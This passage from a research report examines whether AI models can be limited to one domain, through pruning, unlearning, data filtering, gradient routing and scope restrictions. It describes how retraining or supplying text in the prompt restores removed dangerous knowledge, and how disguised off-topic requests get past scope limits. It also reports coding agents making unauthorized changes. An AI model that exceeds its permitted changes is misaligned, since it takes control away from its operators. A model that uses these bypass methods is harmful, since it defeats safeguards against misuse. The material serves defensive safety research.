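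General models tend to outperform specialised ones on more open-ended work. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma was among the best models at classifying specific disorders and answering multiple-choice questions, but it scored 81.7 per cent on treatment planning, against 96.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 per cent and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9 per cent. ChatGPT-5 Thinking also outperformed specialised clinical systems in a blinded study of breast cancer advice, reported in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*.

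OpenEvidence is a specialised tool that many American doctors use. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 doctors to compare its answers with those of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, without telling them which was which. The doctors rated OpenEvidence highest on all five criteria. On accuracy, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by about 25 percentage points. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company helped to collect the data. The tool's lead was smaller among doctors who did not already use it, and on questions from another source.

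A study in *Nature Medicine* had reached the opposite conclusion shortly before, finding that general models beat specialized ones on benchmark questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging a conflict of interest and arguing, among other things, that the general models had probably seen the questions in training. The researchers stand by their results and disclosures. They also had doctors judge the systems' answers to 100 real clinical questions, and the general models won there too. Because the two studies conflict, it isn't clear which kind of system gives doctors better answers.

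Even if the specialists clearly won, that would be little evidence about whether narrow training is enough. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out that the competing systems differ in age, scale and design as well as in specialisation. Many of the specialists also aren't narrow in the sense that matters for safety. MedGemma lost only a little of its general ability when Google specialised it, so it is still a broadly capable model with extra medical training. Feng and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation for its users, which don't require the underlying model to lack knowledge of other subjects. These comparisons give a hospital good reasons to buy a specialist, including a much lower running cost in MedGemma's case, but they do not show that a developer could have left out the broad pretraining.

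### What an agent has to know

Researchers can also prove mathematically what an agent must have learned if it can do certain things, regardless of its training data. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability P. A world model is an estimate of these probabilities for every state and action. The paper's theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that some series of actions leads from any state to any other.

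People give the agent goals made up of at most *n* steps, such as fetching a part, carrying it to a machine and fitting it. The agent need not be perfect. Its chance of achieving each goal only has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows how such an agent acts can calculate a world model from its behaviour alone, with an error in each probability P of no more than

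√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the limit rises to about 0.14. The limit falls as goals get longer, so even an unreliable agent must have learned much about its environment if it can carry out very long plans.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot is about to push a sticky door 100 times and can aim for the door to open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose the more likely outcome. An observer can vary the threshold and estimate how often the door opens from the point where the robot's choice switches. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents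 did well on average.

Agents with only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action, even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. Agents need a world model when they have to plan several steps ahead.

An earlier theorem concerns changes in the environment instead of the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that if an agent decides well under a large enough set of these changes, its decisions contain an approximate causal model of which variables affect which others. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. To assess these patients well without first going through trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how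 the diseases produce symptoms.

This theorem makes strong assumptions too. It assumes that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and that the agent's decisions do not affect the environment, as when a program labels an X-ray. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have a less complete model.

Together, the two results imply that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. In a familiar environment, an agent can rely on the correlation between air pressure and barometer readings. If someone may tamper with the barometer, the agent also has to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round.

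Neither theorem requires an agent to know about everything. A chess program's environment is only a chessboard, and Richens and Everitt's causal model includes only variables that affect the agent's performance. The theorems are therefore compatible with a superhuman system in a small, self-contained domain. They are much less encouraging about narrow jobs in a large environment. If the Python assistant has to keep a shop's website running for a year while the shop's software, suppliers and customers change, it will need to have learned how all of these affect the website, even though its job is only to write Python.

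Training an agent for a single purpose may not limit it to that purpose. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other objective that depends on the same variables. An agent that knows a computer network well enough to defend it in all circumstances also has much of the information needed to attack it.

Richens and colleagues stress that they proved only that an agent's behaviour contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They also assume that the agent sees everything, which is unrealistic for most jobs, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments. Nobody can list every possible state of a workplace such as an office, so how much a language model must know to do a real job is still an empirical question.

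### Many skills or one ability

Michaud and colleagues describe two possible explanations of why general models are so capable. A model may have learned many separate circuits, parts of the network that each handle a particular kind of task. Engineers should then be able to make a strong specialist by transferring only the circuits it needs, which is why the researchers also try cutting general networks down. Alternatively, the model's intelligence may come from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. It would then be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one, because whatever made it good at programming would also make it good at other things.

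Correlations between test scores seem to suggest a single algorithm. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor, in effect one overall score per model, accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 per cent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40 to 60 per cent.

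But separate skills can improve together. Pupils at a well-funded school may do better in both French and chemistry, even though knowing French doesn't help with chemistry. Developers likewise tend to increase computing power and every kind of data at once, and Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size. Krakauer adds that different companies' models learn from overlapping data, that newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything, and that developers all aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since the early twentieth century, when Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores would correlate if the tests merely drew on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

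Some evidence also suggests that models have more than one underlying ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number per model predicts most scores well, but cites another analysis that found a second component, which distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, with only moderate correlations between them. Krakauer found that the main factor's share of the variation fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent after reasoning models appeared. Tests that require a long search for an answer seemed to be separating from tests of recall. The 64 per cent figure comes from only four models, so it may well be due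 to chance.

The evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations better than either alone. Factual knowledge seems fairly separable, since a modest model with medical training can match much larger ones at recalling medical facts. Reasoning seems to be shared more widely across domains, which would explain why MedGemma fell behind when it had to plan a patient's treatment. If so, a narrow system could do without most of a general model's facts but would keep much of its reasoning ability, which it could apply to any new facts it was given.

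This reading is tentative because nearly all the models in these studies come from developers who wanted them to be good at everything. Removing one domain from a model and measuring what else it loses would be a much more direct test.

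## Can unwanted domains be removed from a general model?

Engineers can try to narrow a general model by keeping one chosen domain and discarding everything else, which is how the Python company would get its assistant, or by removing a few dangerous domains and keeping the rest. The second aim is much more modest. A model without knowledge of pandemic viruses is less useful to a bioterrorist, but it is still a general-purpose AI, with nearly all the breadth that Aguirre thinks makes such systems hard to predict.

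Eric Drexler described an early plan for the first aim. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined a time when AI systems could already write better AI systems and nobody understood what the results contained. Developers would tell such a system to rewrite itself to be as small as possible while still passing tests of its ability to learn:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, minimum description length)) → distilled AI.

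The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, and the second is the system it rewrites. The description length is, roughly, the amount of information needed to specify the result. Facts take a lot of information to specify, and a good learner can pick them up again, so the rewriting should remove them. Nobody can work out the vocabulary of Chinese by reasoning alone, so a system that has lost it can't get it back unless someone supplies it. Developers would then copy the nearly empty learner and teach each copy one subject, such as aircraft design, from a controlled set of materials. They could also restore each copy to its saved state after every job so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge.

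Drexler acknowledged that it can be very hard to judge how much a system could infer from what people have taught it. Today's methods have the same difficulty.

### Cutting a model down to Python

Distillation is now usually simpler than Drexler's plan. Engineers train a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher", using only inputs from the domain they want. Pruning removes parts of a trained network. Both methods are meant to keep a model's abilities in a chosen domain and discard the rest.

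Michaud and colleagues, whose parity experiments showed that a narrow skill can depend on broader training, also tried both methods. To decide what to prune, they scored each part *g* of a network by how much its removal changed the network's average loss on the wanted task:

s_g = |average of (L(θ) − L(θ without g))|.

Here θ is the network's weights and L is the loss, a measure of error. The parts with the lowest scores were removed first. This would be an easy way to make a specialist model if each skill had its own set of neurons.

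Pruning often failed to fully remove an unwanted skill from small neural networks. Researchers trained the networks on two unrelated families of parity problems, then pruned them to keep only the ability to solve one family. A little retraining could often restore some of the ability to solve the other. How entangled the two abilities were depended heavily on the networks' random initialization.

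A further round of training separated them better. The researchers trained on the wanted family alone and added a penalty to the loss,

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²),

which pushes the weights of a whole neuron towards zero together. Neurons that contributed little to the wanted family then shut down, and the unwanted family did not come back at any level of pruning.

They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about a billion weights, to specialise it in predicting Python code. Pruning quickly made its predictions worse, but modest extra training on Python repaired most of the damage. For a given final size and amount of training data, the pruned models did better than small models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. However, the pruned models benefited from Meta's original pretraining, so the result is useful mainly to a company that already has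 a general model.

Pruning at random worked about as well as pruning by score after the researchers retrained the models, so they had apparently not identified a separate set of Python neurons with their scores. This casts doubt on the hope that engineers could transfer only a few relevant circuits into a specialist.

Michaud and colleagues did not test whether the pruned language models had lost their other skills, which they list as a limitation. The smaller models were good at Python, but it is unknown whether they were narrow. The parity networks are a reason for caution, because a skill that seemed to be gone from them could return after brief retraining.

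### Why unlearning is easy to reverse

Unlearning usually aims only to remove one dangerous domain. In a standard method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), engineers fine-tune the finished model so that text from that domain produces internal activity resembling a random pattern, while activity on other text stays the same. The model then answers questions about that domain badly.

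But unlearned knowledge often comes back after very little retraining. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) used RMU to suppress children's stories about forests in a small language model, and retraining on just 64 such stories undid most of the effect. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) likewise says that fine-tuning on a few examples can rapidly reverse unlearning.

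The likely explanation is that unlearning makes knowledge hard to reach without erasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a model treated with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the model rapidly regained its suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology. Since the articles weren't chosen to teach that biology, most of it must still have been in the weights.

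This matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can retrain. It also means a low score immediately after unlearning is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability. A better test is to compare the amount of retraining needed to restore the capability with the amount of training needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering keeps a model from learning unwanted knowledge, which avoids the problem of erasing it later. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. For ethical reasons, they tested this with a public set of fairly harmless questions about related subjects, such as virology and viral gene editing.

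Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two technical terms from a list that another language model had compiled from biology papers. This took out about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training, including plenty of harmless biology. A gentler version sent suspicious documents in the final stage to a small classifier, a model trained to sort them, which let many of them back in. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

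The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. To test how durable the filtering was, they retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to this retraining, whereas earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on Wikipedia did not change their scores, as one would expect if the knowledge was absent.

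This is still a small obstacle in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good material. The test questions and collection of papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A government or a well-funded group could presumably overcome both obstacles.

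*DETER* (2026) examines whether developers could make a model even harder to retrain on excluded material by using that material during pretraining instead of discarding it. In an earlier attempt to slow retraining, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology, but this seemed to make them only slightly slower to learn the real subject later. The false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to guess better.

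### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a scientific abstract containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and draw conclusions from the abstracts, even though they lacked the facts themselves.

Circuit breaking made it harder for an attacker to get around filtering by supplying the removed text, because it interferes with the processing of dangerous biology wherever the text comes from. Combining the two methods therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained them and supplied the removed text.

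How much this matters depends on what the user already has. Someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to repeat its contents, although a capable model could also explain the paper, combine it with others and help when an experiment fails. A company that keeps its weights private could use the weakness to its advantage by giving vetted scientists a version of the model connected to a database of restricted papers, and everyone else a version without the database.

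Filtering also seems to work much better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require any particular fact. A model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Filtering is thus mainly a way to limit capability, and its success in removing knowledge of virology gives little reason to expect that it would prevent dishonesty.

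### Removing medicine word by word

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only part of a document is dangerous. It can also miss a few dangerous sentences in an otherwise harmless document. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore compared removing documents with removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

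The researchers first identified which tokens were medical. They applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe in words, to an existing language model. About 600 of these features related to medicine. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled suitable neighbouring tokens, so that the label covered the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute, and ran it on the training data.

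There were two ways to filter a token. Loss masking left a medical token in the model's input but gave no training signal for predicting it. Removal also withheld the training signal, and it replaced the token with a blank placeholder so that the model never saw it. Either method could filter a sentence about food poisoning in a cooking article without filtering the recipes.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. They call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold.

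The figure does not mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the missing knowledge. When the researchers retrained their largest models on medical papers, restoring the knowledge took about 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The 7,000 figure is also less exact than it looks, because the models spanned about a hundredfold range of computation and the figure seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

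Other tests confirmed that the models had lost their medical knowledge. They scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Their written answers were often empty or false, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects hardly changed. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens hurt biology scores less than removing documents did.

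This is some of the most direct evidence that one body of knowledge can be separated from others. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because models this small can do little of it. A much larger model might lose something harder to detect, such as practice in weighing uncertain evidence, which is common in medical writing.

Token filtering also made it easier to train models to refuse medical questions. After a little of this training, token-filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because a model can easily distinguish familiar material from material it has never seen. Models trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

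Labelling errors are a serious weakness of filtering. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing anything that looked remotely medical, but this made the models worse at everything else.

### Giving dangerous knowledge its own place

Gradient routing can remove a domain even when nobody can label all of it. Engineers leave the dangerous material in the training data but try to make the model store what it learns from that material in one known place, which they later delete. The name comes from the gradient, the set of numbers the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight after an example. Engineers block some of those adjustments depending on the example's subject.

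Cloud and colleagues call their version for language models Expand, Route, Ablate. They add neurons to the network, steer what it learns from labelled examples into those neurons, and then delete them. Brief further training on harmless text repairs the damage.

When labelled examples are routed to one part of a network, related knowledge tends to end up there too. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position. They call this absorption. Once part of the network is good at handling a subject, it helps with unlabelled examples too, which leaves less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the subject separately.

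They also routed 20 words and word fragments, including "virus" and "PCR", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. After deleting the chosen neurons, they retrained the model briefly, first on general text and then on two virology documents. Its loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on general text. Leaving the 20 routed terms out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the deletion had affected more than the model's handling of those terms.

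Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and called the new version Selective Gradient Masking. It works as follows:

1. Engineers reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted domain. The weights there are θ_forget, and all the others are θ_retain.
2. They sort the training data into examples that are clearly unwanted, examples that are clearly harmless, and a large unlabelled remainder.
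3. For an unwanted example, the whole network makes a prediction, but training adjusts only θ_forget.
4. For a harmless example, they set θ_forget to zero before the network makes its prediction. The rest of the network thus learns to manage without the reserved part.
5. Unlabelled examples train the whole network in the normal way.
6. When training ends, they set θ_forget to zero permanently.

The researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, so the model could still learn some biology from articles on medicine. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which took out a great deal of harmless knowledge.

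Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. Its final performance on neighbouring subjects fell between that of the two filtered models. It also slightly reduced general ability, equivalent to wasting about 5 per cent of the computation. Filtering caused no such loss because it freed some of the training budget for other subjects.

| Method | Tokens of biology needed to restore normal performance |
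|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Some of the new method's resistance to retraining may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared a model trained with the method to a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, the two models relearned biology at about the same rate.

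Selective Gradient Masking has its main advantage over filtering when labels are wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They hid a share of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled data, as if a classifier had missed them. Filtering quickly became less effective, because the model learned from every story that got through. With Selective Gradient Masking, most of what the model learned from the missed stories went into the reserved weights.

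In one run the method missed 144 million Spanish tokens, 20 per cent of the total. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition. The model's English was somewhat worse. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was missed, it was about as good as a filtered model's was four-fifths of the way through training.

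A developer could also keep the reserved weights for trusted customers and delete them for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends this idea to several removable modules, so that one training run produces versions with different sets of capabilities. For example, a hospital could get the virology module and a security company could get the hacking module. This comes closer to producing a family of restricted models than removing a single subject does, but each version would still have broad general knowledge.

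### How much depends on small models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller and weaker than the ones people worry about.

| Study | What it tried to do | Largest language model | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Keep Python | About 1 billion weights | Prediction of Python code |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Remove dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | Answers to factual questions |
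| Rathi and Radford | Remove medicine | 1.8 billion | Text prediction, exams and written answers |
| Cloud and colleagues | Remove virology | 0.7 billion | Text prediction |
| Shilov and colleagues | Remove biology | 0.25 billion | Text prediction |

Some trends in these studies are encouraging. Filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models, and leakage fell as Shilov and colleagues increased the size of their Spanish and English models from 8 million to 64 million weights. But these trends cover a small range of model sizes and may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

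There are also reasons to expect filtering to become less effective as models grow further. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses could be enough to teach them the unwanted domain. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. They also relied on labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which the developer of the world's most capable model could not do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how much filtering larger models need and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless.

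Developers have adopted filtering anyway, though they differ in how much they filter. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering is the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences. The developers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The general language model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) had filters for personal data and sexual content, but filters for more specific harms were still planned.

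### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare large-scale example in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-weight class, with more than 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights and did not want the model to extend what freely available systems could do in cyberattacks, so it removed material about them from training. It wanted to keep the model's general programming ability.

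Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3.

Moonshot tried to leave hacking out of the model's training, and the cuts doubled its failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Even so, the released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor, K3, and kept about five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement.

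One explanation is that the model rebuilt the skill from general ability. To exploit a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, try something, and learn from the error message. Ordinary debugging teaches all of these skills. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model received much more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of kinds of tasks. Practice in writing and repairing programs could have improved its hacking without any examples of attacks.

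But the model may also have retained knowledge from before the filtering. Constantin and Maier both describe K3.1 Pro as K3 with a great deal of further training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot removed the material from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks. If K3 learned about attacks in its original pretraining, filtering the later stages would not have erased that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford, by contrast, filtered from the start. Moonshot's filter may also have missed some material.

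These explanations could all be partly right, and the three published scores are not enough to tell them apart. To measure how much hacking ability a model can rebuild, a developer would have to filter a large model's training data from the start of pretraining, train the model heavily on ordinary programming, and then test it. Still, the Kimi result shows that removing the obvious material from later training does not stop a dangerous skill from improving as related skills improve.

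Virology was comparatively easy to remove because much of it consists of particular facts, which a model cannot deduce from unrelated text. Hacking depends more on skills that the model also needs for legitimate work. The Python company could probably leave virology out of its assistant without making it much less useful. Leaving out hacking would be much harder, because an assistant that can find and fix a security flaw in a customer's program has most of the skill needed to exploit one.

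## Can a general model be confined to one domain in use?

A company can also leave a model's knowledge intact and try to stop the model from using it outside one domain. This is much cheaper than removing the knowledge, and it works even with a rented model whose weights the company never sees. The simplest way is to put the restriction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The Python company might write that its assistant answers questions about Python and declines everything else.

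### Instructions

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow such instructions. It used system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the assistant's job, what it could and couldn't discuss, and how to decline. In English, each assistant received 50 relevant questions and 3,351 irrelevant ones from a standard set of exam questions. A language model also reworded every irrelevant question to look relevant without changing its meaning.

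If A is the share of relevant questions that a model accepts, and R is the average share of plain and disguised off-topic questions that it refuses, then

score = 2AR / (A + R).

A model that accepts everything, or refuses everything, scores 0. These are some of the English results, in rounded percentages:

| Model | Relevant, accepted | Plain off-topic, refused | Disguised off-topic, refused | Score |
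|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 100 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99 | 98 | 63 | 89 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73 | 100 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99 | 99 | 29 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 8 | 78 | 60 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100 | 70 | 4 | 54 |

All these models are more than a year old, and the best already scored near the top of the scale, so the low scores are weak evidence about today's leading systems. They do show that how well a model stays within its scope is hard to predict from its other abilities. Switching on step-by-step reasoning cut the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from 97 per cent to 38 per cent, but raised the 30-billion-parameter version's from 82 per cent to nearly 100.

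A reminder after each question to focus on the system prompt raised Llama-3.3's score from 54 to 95. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse 43 per cent of relevant questions, up from 3 per cent.

Scope matters more when a model acts. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks each. With ordinary requests, Claude Code made unauthorized changes in 13 tasks, Qwen Code in 24 and Codex in 54. When the requests stated exactly what the agents could change, none of them made unauthorized changes. This is encouraging for the Python company, but someone has to state the permitted changes accurately for every task.

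*ScopeBench* (2026) tests agents on security tasks in which going out of bounds may help them reach the goal. Models with very similar capability differed considerably in how well they stayed within scope. Agents can also fail to notice a boundary. According to *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), an agent for designing drug molecules seldom recognised that a requested class of molecule was outside its scope.

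A company can restrict a model's tools instead of relying on its judgement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet or run code. Ordinary software enforces these limits, whatever the model writes. Restricting tools helps less with the Python assistant, because it needs to run code, which can do almost anything.

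### Training a model to decline

Developers can also train a model to refuse off-topic requests, which makes the restriction less dependent on the wording of a prompt. Teaching the model where the boundary lies is difficult. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training a model to refuse only the harmful part of a topic. The training data included nearly 12,000 harmless requests that looked dangerous, to discourage the model from refusing the whole topic. The usual method, in which a model writes its own example refusals, had silently dropped about a fifth of the prompts, including hard ones.

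Activation steering pushes a model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusal while the model runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that this made models that handle images and text refuse out-of-scope questions reliably, with few wrongful refusals. Lei and colleagues had less success with three small language models. Steering raised the models' scores by 3 to 17 points, and the researchers had to search for the right layer and strength for each model and task.

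### Separate classifiers

The Python company could instead put a second, much smaller model in front of its assistant to filter out off-topic requests. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe such classifiers built at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They had no real requests to train on before launch, so they had GPT-4o write system prompts with relevant and irrelevant requests for each. On about 17,000 new synthetic examples, the best classifier caught 99 per cent of the off-topic requests, and 99 per cent of the requests it flagged were off topic.

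One of the classifiers also flagged 99 per cent of a standard collection of harmful requests, although it was trained only to detect irrelevant ones. Most harmful requests have nothing to do with a typical assistant's job. Such a classifier would help the Python company block requests about pathogens, but it would probably help much less with requests to write malware.

Real requests are harder to classify. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested classifiers at JPMorgan on 200 real queries to a chatbot about cash management, of which 46 were off topic. Their best classifier was right 76 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 77 per cent that would come from letting every query through. It was still more useful, scoring 0.66 on a measure that gives on-topic and off-topic queries equal weight, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and about 0.44 for letting everything through. The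 test was small and the classifier was trained on only 500 queries, but this is a reason not to rely on results from invented requests.

### One million requests

Even a much better detector makes many mistakes when off-domain requests are rare. Suppose the Python assistant receives one million requests, of which 1 per cent are off-domain, and its detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest:

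- 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 off-domain requests get through.
- 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800 legitimate requests are refused.

The detector refuses 29,300 requests in all, and about two-thirds of them are legitimate.

The company can change this balance by moving the threshold, the score above which the detector refuses a request. The table shows the effect, assuming the scores of legitimate and off-domain requests follow two bell curves of equal width, placed to match the example.

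| Off-domain requests caught | Legitimate requests flagged | Off-domain requests let through | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 2,000 | about 2,100 |
| 90% | 0.8% | 1,000 | about 7,700 |
| 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 |
| 99% | 8.5% | 100 | about 84,000 |
| 99.9% | 27% | 10 | about 269,000 |

To stop another 400 off-domain requests, the company would have to turn away about 64,000 more legitimate ones. That makes little sense if the 400 are harmless, such as requests for recipes. If a single one could lead to a disaster, even the strictest threshold in the table lets too many through. A domain detector is therefore better at keeping an assistant on topic than at preventing rare, very harmful events. People who try to get around a restriction can also make any of these methods less reliable than in ordinary use.

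### Reading internal activity

A detector can also examine what happens inside the model as it reads a request. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, did this with two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, the tools that Rathi and Radford used to find medical features, to translate the activity in each layer into about 16,000 features. Their method needs examples only from the permitted domain and doesn't change the model:

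1. For each example, average each feature's activity over the whole text, discard features that are common in all kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest in each layer.
2. Count how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Give a new request a high score if its features form pairs that were rare in the examples.

The probability in the third step is

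p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD),

where C(i, j) is the number of times the pair occurred, N(i) is the total for all pairs that begin with i, and D is the number of features. The small constant α keeps a new pair from having a probability of zero. The request's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs and layers.

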